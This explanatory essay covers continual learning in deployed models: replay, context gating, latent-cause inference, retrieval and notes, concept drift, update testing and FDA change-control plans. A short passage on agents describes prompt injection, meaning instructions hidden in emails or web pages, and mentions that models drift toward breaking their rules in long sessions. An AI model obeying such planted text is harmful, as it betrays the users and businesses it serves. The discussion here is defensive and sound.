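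The jointly trained network in the earlier comparison learned all ten handwritten digits by minimising a loss, which directly contradicts Ibias's further conclusion that a single huge network will be unable to solve several different tasks. Replay is also a form of optimisation, with extra terms in the loss, and it cut Qwen's average forgetting on TRACE to less than a point.

Training a network only on new data does not, in general, guarantee that its old outputs will stay the same, and in large networks some will almost certainly change. Ibias is right that replay usually reduces forgetting without eliminating it. This is a reason to test old abilities after every update, but not to give up optimisation.

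As an alternative, Ibias tested an algorithm called Unsupervised Cognition, which builds representations of its inputs instead of adjusting weights to minimise a loss. It scored 95.32 per cent on a breast-cancer dataset and got the same score after learning a diabetes dataset. Ibias explains that the algorithm builds separate representations for the two datasets. Two ordinary neural networks, one for each dataset, would pass the same test, and Ibias accepts that separately optimised modules can avoid forgetting.

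## Giving the system information about its context

Separate networks can't interfere with each other, but the system has to choose which one to use. A bank with one fraud model for ordinary weeks and another for holiday weeks must know which kind of week it is. It could check a calendar or infer this from recent purchases. With a language model, the bank could also put the information in the prompt or in a store of documents that the model can search.

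### Switching back to a stored model

A reliable context label makes recurring drift fairly easy to handle. In an example from *Context-Aware Analytics in MOM Applications*, a factory uses a model to predict whether incoming aluminium will lead to defective products. The factory then replaces its welding robot with one that tolerates poor material, which makes the model inaccurate, so engineers train a second one. When the new robot later goes for maintenance and the old one returns, the software looks up which robot is in use and switches back to the first model without retraining or waiting for newly labelled data.

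If the current context isn't on record, the software picks the model for the most similar past context. This is risky because two robots can have similar records but handle poor aluminium differently. A stored model can also go out of date while unused, for instance if the old robot's parts have worn. The paper describes the scheme but doesn't test it.

Storing a model for every context also divides the data among the models. With five robots, four suppliers and three products, the factory has 60 combinations, and it may have very few examples of most of them.

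### Context-dependent gating

In *Alleviating catastrophic forgetting using context-dependent gating and synaptic stabilization*, Masse, Grant and Freedman (2018) used one network for all the tasks but a different part of it for each. For every task, they picked 80 per cent of the hidden units at random and set their activations to zero whenever the network worked on that task. A silenced unit has no effect on the output, so training on the task doesn't change its weights.

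This can work better than adding the context as an ordinary input. In the earlier holiday example, the detector estimated the fraud rate as b + v·h, and training on holiday weeks spoiled the estimate for ordinary weeks because it changed both weights. Suppose the estimate is instead b·(1 − h) + v·h, where h is still 1 in holiday weeks and 0 in ordinary ones. The detector receives the same information, but training on holiday weeks now changes only v, and the estimate for ordinary weeks stays at 30 per cent.

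The drawback is that v has to start from scratch, even if ordinary weeks could teach the system something about holiday weeks. Masse and colleagues accept that their method, in its current form, probably doesn't let learning one task help with another.

Their gates also overlap. A weight between the two hidden layers is in use only if the units at both ends are active, so each task uses 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of these weights. After 100 tasks, each of them has been used in about four tasks on average, and each weight between the input and the first hidden layer in about 20. Gating therefore reduces interference without removing it, so Masse and colleagues combined it with weight penalties, namely EWC and synaptic intelligence (SI), which estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards.

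They tested the methods on two sequences of 100 tasks. The first used handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, as in the EWC experiments. The second used small photographs from ImageNet. Each task in it had ten new classes, but all tasks used the same ten output units. The table shows average accuracy over all 100 tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Told which task it is? | Digits | Photographs |
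|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | No | 19.1% | 10.5% |
| SI | No | 82.3% | 12.3% |
| Gating | Yes | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| SI, with the task as an extra input | Yes | 89.6% | 42.7% |
| SI and gating | Yes | 95.4% | 50.7% |

For comparison, the network reached 98.5 per cent on a single digit task. On the photographs, networks that started afresh on each task and didn't have to remember the others averaged 56.5 per cent.

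Gating alone scored 97.1 per cent after ten digit tasks, but it was not enough for 100. Gating combined with SI still scored 90.7 per cent after 500 digit tasks, while SI alone scored 54.9 per cent.

Masse and colleagues explain this by how much the weights can still change. Under SI alone, nearly every weight becomes important to some old task, so the penalty leaves little room to learn. With gating, many weights have had little use. When the network learned the hundredth digit task, the weights between its hidden layers moved almost seven times as far with gating as without it, but most of the movement was in weights that mattered little to the old tasks.

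Gating accounts for only part of the improvement over SI alone, which didn't receive the task's identity. On the photographs, adding the identity as an ordinary input accounts for about 30 of the 38 points gained, and gating for the other eight. Also on the photographs, EWC without gating reached 54.9 per cent when each task had its own set of ten outputs, compared with 52.4 per cent for EWC with gating and shared outputs. But using separate outputs needs 1,000 output units and advance knowledge of all the classes.

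Gating helped more on 20 tasks borrowed from neuroscience experiments. One task was to indicate the direction in which dots were moving, and another was to indicate the opposite direction. With SI and the task as an extra input, average accuracy was 80.0 per cent and the worst task scored 43.1. With SI and gating, the average was 98.2 and the worst task scored 92.9.

Some other designs need more parts as contexts accumulate. *Avoiding Catastrophe* also describes networks that learn digit tasks in sequence, up to 100 of them. Each hidden unit has a separate segment for recognising each task's context, so 100 tasks require 100 segments per unit.

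### When the label is missing or wrong

Masse and colleagues gave their network the identity of the task it was facing, which they say their method can't infer. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple case in which such information is essential. The action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if they differ. If both contexts are equally common, an agent that knows the context can earn 1 every time, while one that doesn't will average 0.5 whatever it does.

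But an agent that trusts a label that is always wrong earns zero, so a bad label can be worse than none. We can work out how bad it has to be for the fraud detector. Suppose foreign purchases come equally from ordinary weeks, with 30 per cent fraud, and holiday weeks, with 5 per cent. A detector that always has the right label has an average logarithmic loss of 0.405. With the wrong label, it has a loss of 0.667. A detector with no label estimates 17.5 per cent throughout, for a loss of 0.464. The labelled detector therefore does worse than the unlabelled one once more than about 22.5 per cent of the labels are wrong. (This assumes that the labels were right during training. A detector that trained on unreliable labels would learn to rely on them less.)

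Correct labels don't guarantee success either. Biedenkapp cautions that adding the context to an agent's other inputs is not a complete solution, because some algorithms benefit from it less than others and may need very different training settings. The agent's own actions can also change the context. A robot drains its battery as it works, so if it reads the battery level only at the start of a job, it may be relying on an outdated reading by the end.

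### Inferring the context from errors

Often nobody supplies a label. Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring the World*, point out that a person or animal rarely knows for certain that the context has changed, or whether a changed context is new or one it has met before. Latent-cause models treat the context as a hidden variable and estimate it from the data. A typical version works like this:

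1. The system stores a predictor for each context it has identified.
2. When new data arrive, it calculates how probable they are under each stored predictor. A predictor that makes large errors gives the data a low probability. The system also calculates how probable the data would be in a context it hasn't met.
3. It multiplies each result by a prior weight. The prior usually favours common contexts and the context that was active a moment ago, and gives a small weight to a new one.
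4. It picks the context with the largest product and updates only that predictor. If "new" wins, it creates another predictor.

Suppose the bank has labelled 40 batches of foreign purchases from ordinary weeks and 10 from holiday weeks. Each context's prior weight is its number of batches, plus 10 if the last batch came from that context. The last batch was ordinary, so the weights are 50 for ordinary weeks, 10 for holiday weeks and 1 for a new context. The next batch contains 20 purchases, one of them fraudulent. For a new context, the bank treats every number of frauds from 0 to 20 as equally likely.

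| Context | Prior weight | Probability of 1 fraud in 20 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (30% fraud) | 50 | 0.007 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Holiday (5% fraud) | 10 | 0.377 | 3.77 | 91% |
| New | 1 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 1% |

The system switches to the holiday predictor and leaves the ordinary one unchanged. If the batch had contained 15 frauds, the new context would have been the most probable, at 96 per cent.

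If a week had twelve frauds, twice the usual number for an ordinary week, the system would still assign 80 per cent probability to "ordinary" because the prior favours it so strongly. The system would then train its ordinary predictor on what may be a new kind of attack, which would cause interference again. A larger prior weight for new contexts would prevent this mistake, but it would also make the system create contexts in response to chance variation.

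A system can also combine predictions instead of choosing one. One model of how people learn movements, which Tabas and colleagues discuss, can use and update several memories at once. For the batch with one fraud, weighting each prediction by its share gives an estimated fraud rate of about 7 per cent instead of 5.

They also warn that a system's behaviour may change suddenly because it has inferred a different context, even though all its memories are intact. This resembles spurious forgetting. For example, a detector that suddenly does badly in ordinary weeks may still have the right predictor but be using the wrong one.

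Step 2 is difficult for a bank because it requires labels, which may not arrive until the holidays are over. The system would do better with a clue that is available immediately, such as the share of purchases made at airports.

### Sharing what contexts have in common

Completely separate predictors can't learn from one another. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone learning Norwegian and Swedish. "Water" is "vann" in one and "vatten" in the other, so mixing them up causes errors, but "book" is "bok" in both, so the learner only needs to learn it once.

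The LCNet model uses a single network for all contexts. Each time it identifies a new context, it generates a random list of numbers, called a context vector, and feeds this to the hidden layer whenever that context is active. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, which should limit the overlap between contexts.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on four mathematical functions, one after another. Each function was the sum of a part shared by all four and a part unique to that function. An ordinary network forgot much of the earlier functions, LCNet forgot a little, and a model with a separate network for each function forgot nothing. But the separate networks had to learn each function from scratch, whereas LCNet learned the later ones faster. When the researchers removed the context vector after training, LCNet produced only the shared part.

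This is good evidence about how to store what the contexts share, but it hardly tests how well the models can infer the context. Every example came with a 128-digit signal identifying the function, with only a tenth of the digits flipped at random. The researchers kept the noise low so that all the models would identify the context correctly.

Another approach is to let the gates adapt to errors. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* describes a test in which the correct label for the same picture depends on the task, so that a handwritten 4 is labelled 4 in the first task and 2 in the second. After the first few switches, the model with fast gates quickly recovered its accuracy each time, while a comparison model prone to forgetting had to keep relearning the tasks. The test had only two tasks and started from a network that could already recognise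 digits.

### Learning in blocks or in mixed order

People sometimes learn better without mixing old and new examples, the standard protection against interference. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants predicted what would happen next in short stories set in a café or a bar. Each story had three scenes. In the café, scene 1 led to scene 4 and scene 2 to scene 3. In the bar, scene 1 led to scene 3 and scene 2 to scene 4. Participants saw the location at the start of each story, but nobody told them that it mattered.

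Some participants learned in blocks, with long runs of stories from one location. For others, the location alternated from story to story. Those who learned in blocks did much better in the final test, where the locations came in random order. An ordinary recurrent network does better when the locations alternate, because training in blocks causes interference.

Latent-cause models can explain the human result. In a long run of café stories, scene 1 is always followed by scene 4, so the first bar story produces a clear error and a reason to create a second context. When the stories alternate, it is easier to lump the two locations together and conclude that scene 1 leads to either scene about half the time. A simple latent-cause model and LCNet both reproduced the advantage of blocks. However, the simple model did so when the researchers set it to expect contexts to persist, so the fit doesn't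 prove that people make the same assumption.

The advantage of practising in blocks isn't universal. Shivkumar, Lengyel and Wolpert (2025) write in *Curriculum effects in multitask learning through the lens of contextual inference* that people who practise movements in blocks seem to learn faster but retain much less than those who practise them in random order. Perceptual and cognitive learning tend to benefit from blocks.

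Reproducing the benefit in a larger network can also require changes to the training method. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* reports success with a single hidden layer, but training became unstable with a second layer and real pictures of trees. Training worked again after the researchers applied one kind of update only to the weights that carried the task signal.

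The best order for the training data therefore depends on the learner. Shuffling helps an ordinary network find weights that work in every context, but it may hurt a system that first has to detect that there is more than one context.

### Whether finding the relevant feature prevents forgetting

Jin's agent found the relevant feature, packet size, but kept its old rule in a separate model. The simulation therefore does not show whether finding the feature would also prevent forgetting in a network that shares weights across contexts.

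Lu and colleagues' ordinary network is close to a direct test. It received the signal identifying the function as an input, yet it still forgot severely. On the neuroscience tasks, Masse and colleagues' network also received the task identity, and it had a weight penalty as well, yet its accuracy on one task was only 43.1 per cent. The claim therefore doesn't extend to shared weights in general.

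Once a system has found the relevant feature, it can reduce forgetting by using that feature to choose a separate model, switch on a separate set of units or select a context vector. The feature has to control where the system stores new learning, not just serve as another input. But an ordinary input can be enough if training has already found weights that work in every context, as when the bank shuffled the two kinds of week together.

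### Prompts, retrieval and memory

With in-context learning, a developer can often correct a language model's answer without further training. Suppose a shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. A model that learned "30 days" during fine-tuning can still give the right answer if the new policy is in the prompt. The weights don't change, so the correction can't overwrite anything the model has learned, and the shop can reverse it by deleting the policy from the prompt.

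The prompt lasts for only one session. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish learning that uses the prompt from learning that uses an external store, which the system can consult in later sessions, and from learning that changes the weights. The store can hold documents people wrote or notes the system made. In retrieval, software searches the store for text relevant to the current question and adds it to the prompt.

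| Where the information is | How long it lasts | What it avoids | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One session | Retraining and interference | Someone must supply it again next time |
| Retrieved documents | Until someone changes the store | Putting every document in the prompt | Finding the right, current document |
| The system's own notes | Until someone changes the store | Users having to repeat themselves | Choosing what to keep and correcting errors |
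| Weights | Until further training changes them | Having to supply or find the information | Interference and the cost of training |

Retrieval moves part of the drift problem from the weights to the documents. If the shop leaves its old policy among the documents, a search for "how long do I have to return shoes?" will match both versions about equally well. Someone has to delete the old version, though this is much easier than removing "30 days" from billions of weights. If the search finds neither version for 100 of every 1,000 questions, the model may fall back on its weights and answer "30 days" to those 100 customers.

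Notes have the opposite problem because they accumulate. A customer-service system that writes 200 words after each of 50 conversations a day will have 3.65 million words after a year. It can't put all its notes in every prompt, so it must select or summarise them, and it can lose an important sentence in the process.

A system's behaviour can also change while its weights stay frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the probability of an output as p(output | z, x), where x is the latest input and z is the system's state, including its earlier conversation and notes. Training is only one way to change z. They report that current language models can already lose abilities, or become easier to talk into breaking their rules, as a session gets longer. Unlike interference, this doesn't change the weights, so a developer can check for it by clearing the conversation and notes and asking again.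 If the ability returns, the context caused the loss.

### Stale and misleading context in agents

An agent is a system that can take actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund, as well as write answers. Its context includes instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved documents, notes and the results of earlier actions. In *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, Bousetouane (2026) tested how much the context matters by giving the same model three versions of it. The poor version had a vague role, weak tool descriptions and few supporting facts. The second was clearer and better supported. The third added stronger rules and an instruction to ask before changing anything, and it separated instructions from text that outsiders might have written.

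Scores for context quality consistently predicted how agents behaved. For example, agents with better supporting facts were less likely to invent things, and agents with more complete rules were harder to manipulate. The poorest context could be the cheapest to run but lead to the most dangerous behaviour.

The experiment is reasonable evidence that context affects reliability, but weaker evidence about the effect of each part of the context, because the second version improved the role, the tools and the supporting facts together. If behaviour also improved, the score for almost any one of these would have predicted it. Bousetouane is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose testing software produced the scores, so an independent repetition would be useful.

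Adding more context doesn't always help. Bousetouane cites research in which models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input. Retrieved documents can be out of date or irrelevant, and a summary can omit a crucial detail. A mistake in a persistent note is a particular problem because it can affect every later session. For example, an agent that wrongly notes that a customer has agreed to automatic refunds may keep acting on that assumption.

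An attacker can also mislead an agent deliberately through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Labeling this text as untrusted helps, but Bousetouane accepts that it doesn't fully prevent such attacks, because the model processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way. A shop would still want to limit what the agent can do, for instance by requiring a person to approve large refunds.

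### What continual learning still requires

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers have concentrated too much on interference. Large language models are trained in several stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one. Larger models and models with more general training tend to forget less. One reason is that in wider networks, the gradients for different tasks are closer to orthogonal, so a training step on one task changes the loss on another less.

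The trend is encouraging, but Llama 3.1 8B's large losses after supervised fine-tuning (see the previous section) are a reason for caution. According to the essay, scale has reduced interference but not eliminated it.

It argues that there is a bigger gap in cumulative learning, where each thing learned makes the next easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will usually learn another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. A language model can often pick up a new task from its prompt, but there is no general method for carrying that skill into later sessions. Retrieval and notes help only when the relevant text can be found and fits in the prompt.

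Context distillation is one attempt to get past that limit. The developer trains the model to give the same answers without the text in its prompt as it gives with it. The shop's model, for example, would learn to say "14 days" with no policy in the prompt. This frees space in the prompt, but it changes the weights, so interference can return and the shop can no longer undo the change by deleting a sentence.

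The essay leaves open whether a combination of notes, retrieval and occasional distillation will be enough. If it is, the main obstacles are practical, such as the cost of updating a model often or separately for each user. Alternatively, the sharp division between prompt and weights may itself be the problem. Brains also have different kinds of memory, but their timescales overlap, with connections between neurons changing over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime.

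Some systems don't need cumulative learning. A shop that changes its returns policy once a year can put the policy in a prompt, and has little to gain from a model that updates its own weights. The case for cumulative learning is stronger for a system that investigates fraud for years and should get better at recognising methods that nobody has yet written down.

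## Maintaining deployed systems that must both adapt and remember

A bank that keeps a fraud model in service for years must handle both drift and interference, and the remedies conflict. Adapting to drift usually means discarding old data, while protecting against interference means preserving what the model learned from that data.

*Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) points out that most replay methods assume stored examples stay correct. If the users of a recommendation system change their preferences, some of its stored examples become misleading. Reservoir sampling, a common way of choosing what to store, makes this worse because it gives every example the model has seen, old or new, an equal chance of being kept. If a bank's model has seen 90,000 purchases from before a change and 10,000 from after it, about 90 per cent of its stored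 examples will predate the change.

Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) measured the damage on photo datasets in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*. They trained networks with replay on one group of classes after another, and partway through they scrambled the pictures of classes already learned. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary replay and one such change.

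| Stored examples | No change | Change, old examples kept | Change, outdated examples replaced | Change, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 34.4% | 32.4% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
| 5,000 | 66.2% | 47.6% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

The change lowered the result by 2 points with the small store and by nearly 19 with the large one. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a larger store reinforces outdated features for longer. The large store still gave the better result after the change, so this isn't a reason to store less.

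Their remedy is to test each class for drift, delete the stored examples of any class that has drifted, and replace them with newly labelled ones. Here it came close to full relearning with far fewer labels. Both methods beat the "no change" column, probably because they gave the network fresh examples of old classes. On a harder collection with 200 classes and only 500 stored examples, replacement lowered the score of the best-scoring replay method from 10.7 to 7.3 per cent.

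The scrambled pictures are also an easier case than the gift cards. Each picture has only one correct label, so a large enough network could learn the old and new versions together. Old and new gift-card purchases look alike but have contradictory labels.

A more selective replay schedule could make that contradiction worse. *When to Review* (2026) borrows a method from flashcard software and replays the examples a language model currently retains least well. This recovered old knowledge that plain updating lost, and in the larger model it preserved broad abilities that uniform replay degraded. But once a bank's model has learned to treat gift cards as risky, old honest gift-card purchases are among the examples it classifies least accurately, so the schedule would replay them most unless someone had removed them first.

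### What to keep

When a rule changes permanently and someone has written the new rule down, a bank can keep its old records and correct their labels. If it lowers the threshold for suspicious purchases from €5,000 to €3,000, only the purchases between those amounts need a new label.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) automates this. The software compares the old and new definitions, finds the records that depend on the part that changed, and relabels them, sending ambiguous cases to a person. The model then trains on the corrected records, mixed with some unaffected ones to guard against interference. Across several kinds of data, the method reprocessed 14.7 per cent of the records and took 179 seconds per update, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. It found 94.6 per cent of the affected records, so about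 one in twenty presumably kept an outdated label. Lamaakal also designed the benchmark, so the time saving may be smaller elsewhere.

When a change is permanent but unannounced, as with the gift-card fraud, the bank has to infer which examples are out of date. It should drop the old gift-card purchases once it has enough new ones, and keep the examples of cloned cards at petrol stations.

When a disruption is temporary, a system should keep nearly everything it has learned. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that a new rule must stay stable for some time before it can be distinguished from noise, and a short disruption may end before then. In the earlier example of a payment company's fault, instead of retraining, the bank could add an exception that lets repeated purchases through until the company fixes the fault. The bank would miss 200 frauds a week but stop blocking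 9,800 honest purchases. It could delete the exception afterwards, and it should record the dates so that later retraining can exclude those weeks.

For a recurring season, the bank should keep a separate model or set of examples for each version of the rule. How much this helps depends on how long relearning takes. In *Recall or Relearn?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained model with frozen weights that classifies table rows by reading other, labelled rows as context. Just after an old rule returned, the model was 17 to 51 per cent accurate with recent rows as its context, and at least 99 per cent accurate with stored rows from that rule. However, emptying the context and starting again gave 81 to 88 per cent, because about 200 new rows were enough to relearn those rules. In other tests, some rules took 50 rows and others more than 1,000.

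Their formula for the benefit of storing a model adds up how far the relearned model's accuracy falls below the stored model's in each batch, then divides by the number of batches in the season. Suppose a stored model is 95 per cent accurate, while a relearned one reaches 75, 85 and 90 per cent in the second, third and fourth batches and catches up in the fifth. The first batch adds nothing to the sum because no labels have yet arrived to show that the season has changed. The shortfalls add up to 35 points, so storing the model raises average accuracy by 3.5 points over a season of ten batches, but by only 0.9 over a season of 40.

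The examples in each stored segment also have to come from one rule. When Wu and colleagues shifted the segment boundaries by 200 rows, so that some segments contained two rules, the benefit over starting again fell from 3.1 points to −3.7. Their full method searches for the boundaries and also gives weight to recent rows. It beat a plain window of recent rows on 24 of 29 real streams.

On the first day of a change, the bank can't know whether it is permanent, temporary or seasonal. This uncertainty favours responses the bank can undo, such as adding an exception or a second model. It is also a good reason to keep dated copies of the data and the old model.

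### The cost of retraining from scratch

Retraining from scratch is the cleanest way to update a language model's knowledge, but it takes a lot of compute. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) compared it with continued training, using 114 monthly snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. The main models had 3 billion weights. Each continually trained model was first trained on 110 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from the first month. In the larger runs, it was then trained on about 2.9 billion more from each of the next 113 months. The retrained models were a series of seven, trained from scratch at roughly two-year intervals, each on all the months up to that point.

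The table shows the average logarithmic loss per token, minus the loss of the model retrained in July 2024. The fraud detector's loss is also logarithmic, and lower is better.

| Method | Text from earlier months | Text from the current month |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half of each month's data replayed | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replayed, with falling learning rates | −0.002 | 0.016 |
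| Retrained every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Without replay, the models forgot a good deal. With replay and learning rates that fell from month to month, they did about as well on old text as the retrained series. They did better on current text, because the retrained models could be almost two years out of date. Distillation from the previous month's model scored the same as no protection against forgetting.

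The retrained series used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many as the continually trained model's 440 billion. But the last retrained model used only 220 billion, so a developer who needed one model in July 2024, and no earlier versions, could have trained it once with half as many tokens as continued training used. Continued training saves money when users need a current model throughout.

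### General knowledge and fast-changing subjects

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. Li and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics questions and answers, the programmers' site Stack Overflow, and the documentation of two programming libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. The next table shows the same kind of loss for current material. "Equal replay" gives every month seen so far the same share of the training data.

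| Subject | No replay | Half replay | Equal replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Old explanations of theorems are still right, and the snapshots from before 2016 were the most useful for mathematics. Old pages also cover NumPy, which dates from 1995. PyTorch came out in 2016, so earlier pages can't contradict what the model has learned about it, but they take up training time. Under equal replay, the current month makes up less than 1 per cent of the data by the end. Some old answers on Stack Overflow have probably also become wrong.

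No method matched retraining on every test. All of them remained clearly behind it on NumPy, for example.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, are more optimistic. They gave six open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, a single update on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Average accuracy on 13 general tasks stayed within one percentage point of the original for every model. Five of the six improved on questions about recent news, and five improved on questions about older news. (The researchers reported the best learning rate they tried for each model, which may flatter these results slightly.)

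The averages hide a lot of forgetting. On true-or-false questions about older news, the model that improved most, OLMo2-7B, corrected its answers to 26.0 per cent of the questions but got wrong another 9.3 per cent that it had previously answered correctly. Across 191 comparisons, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for every one they gained. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. But no setting produced large gains with almost no losses.

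Öncel and colleagues attribute the good results on older news mainly to the data. Some 60 to 70 per cent of the pages in a new snapshot come from addresses already in earlier snapshots, so training on it unintentionally replays old material. That can't be the whole explanation, because the monthly snapshots in *TiC-LM* also contained repeat visits, and models trained without deliberate replay still got worse on old text. A single update is also much less demanding than the 113 in *TiC-LM*. The tests also differ, since *TiC-LM* mostly measures how well a model predicts whole pages, including their format, whereas a news question tests one fact. On *TiC-LM*'s tests of facts from Wikipedia, models trained without deliberate replay still did fairly well, even on facts that hadn't changed.

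### Testing and releasing an update

Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) claim in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* that self-adapting systems need less maintenance. Such systems may need fewer manual updates, but every automatic update creates a version that nobody has tested, so it is sensible to test each version as if it were a new product.

Maintaining a deployed system starts with fixed tests of its old abilities. The developer should compare the old and new versions question by question, because two versions that both score 90 per cent may fail on different questions. The developer also has to check the answer key. If it still lists 28 as the number of countries in the European Union, a correct update will look like forgetting.

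These tests need to cover facts as well as general skills. When Öncel and colleagues trained one small model at different learning rates, its recall of news facts peaked at 0.00003 and collapsed at higher rates, while its average score on general tasks was still rising at 0.0003. A developer who looked only at the general tasks would have picked a version with damaged factual recall.

Tests of whether an updated model has kept its old abilities should include safety behaviour, with its own pass mark. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests before an update and 970 after it. The number of dangerous answers has tripled, but if safety is one of 20 equally weighted tests, the overall average falls by only 0.1 points. The safety test should also include harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. None of Öncel and colleagues' 13 general tasks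 measured refusals, so their stable average doesn't rule out a similar drop in safety.

The next step is to test both versions on recent data that neither has trained on, to see whether the update has improved anything. A bank should use purchases old enough for most fraud reports to have arrived.

Then the new version runs beside the old one on live cases, while only the old one makes decisions. If the two versions disagree on 800 of 100,000 purchases, staff can check just those 800 to find out which is more accurate. This kind of trial can't show how people will react to the new version, though. A hospital would learn which patients a new sepsis model flags, but not whether doctors would act on its alerts.

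After that, the developer releases the new version to a small share of users and increases the share in stages. Comparing the two groups over the same days helps separate the effect of the update from that of a holiday or a new kind of fraud. Small stages mostly reveal large errors. If a bank handles 10,000 purchases a day and 1 in 100 is fraudulent, a 1 per cent release will include about one fraud a day, far too few to detect a modest drop in the share of fraud the new version catches.

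The developer should decide before release what result will trigger a rollback to the old version. Rolling back requires the old weights, prompt, documents and alert threshold. A threshold that suits one version may be badly wrong for another. Adapters make rollback easier because they leave the original weights untouched, and in Öncel and colleagues' experiments, large enough adapters learned about as much as full training. But rollback doesn't reverse decisions the new version made, and if the update was a response to drift, the old version is still out of date.

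### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Regulators face the same problem when they approve a model that will later change. In the United States, the maker of a medical device ordinarily needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve certain future changes along with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

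The guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. A maker that follows an approved plan doesn't need a new application for every change.

For example, a company might plan to refit a sepsis model every year on recent patients. Its plan could allow a release only if the new version catches at least 80 per cent of the cases in a fixed test set and does at least as well as the old version on recent patients. Extending the model from adults to newborns would probably need a new application.

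This arrangement suits changes that the maker can foresee, and it forces the maker to decide in advance which abilities an update must not damage. It would have been less helpful in March 2020, when no maker had planned for COVID-19 and a hospital's quickest option was to switch the alerts off.

### Whether continual learning is a bottleneck

Late labels can slow a deployed system's adaptation more than the lack of continual learning does, though some researchers call the latter a bottleneck. That term implies that improving other parts of the system achieves little until the bottleneck is fixed. Suppose fraud reports take 42 days to reach a bank that updates its model weekly. A new kind of fraud can then take up to 49 days to affect the model. Nightly updates would cut that to 43 days, even if they caused no interference. Halving the reporting delay would cut it to 28 days.

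In *Sustainable Artificial Intelligence through Continual Learning*, Cossu, Ziosi and Lomonaco (2021) made an early argument that continual learning is necessary for sustainable AI. They argued that retraining on all the old data wastes computing power when the model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that it can involve sending private data from a device to a data centre. They conceded that interference may never be solved completely.

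In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that people are useful at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own mistakes, whereas a language model's ability stays at the level it started with. A longer prompt helps only with what someone can put into words.

There is some evidence that external memory isn't enough. Öncel and colleagues cite work by Dai and colleagues (2025), who found that language models' accuracy on questions about daily news fell between 2020 and 2024. The decline got steeper after the models' training data ended, and retrieval didn't eliminate it. However, the test came from forecasting research, and a model can't retrieve the outcome of an event that nobody has reported yet.

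The other side can point out that, despite the 2.6-fold saving in *TiC-LM*, a developer with enough compute to retrain every two years would get models of broadly similar quality. Öncel and colleagues' updates also took little compute by the standards of the field. A selected set of 6 billion tokens worked about as well as a broader set of 40 billion for most of the models they compared, and the two models they tracked stopped improving within the first third of training. Wu and colleagues' system adapted without changing any weights.

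The dispute is partly about what counts as continual learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes adaptation as now happening during pretraining, later training and use. By that standard, a frozen model with good notes and a yearly update already learns continually. Patel would presumably reply that such a model still doesn't learn a job the way an employee does.

"Bottleneck" therefore seems wrong as a general description of deployed systems. An assistant that answers questions about a shop's policies needs current documents, and the bank above needs faster labels. The word fits better for an agent that must improve at the same work for years, when much of what it learns is hard to write down. A fair test would give two copies of the same agent a year of such work and the same budget. One copy would have only notes and retrieval, and the other would also get regular weight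 updates.
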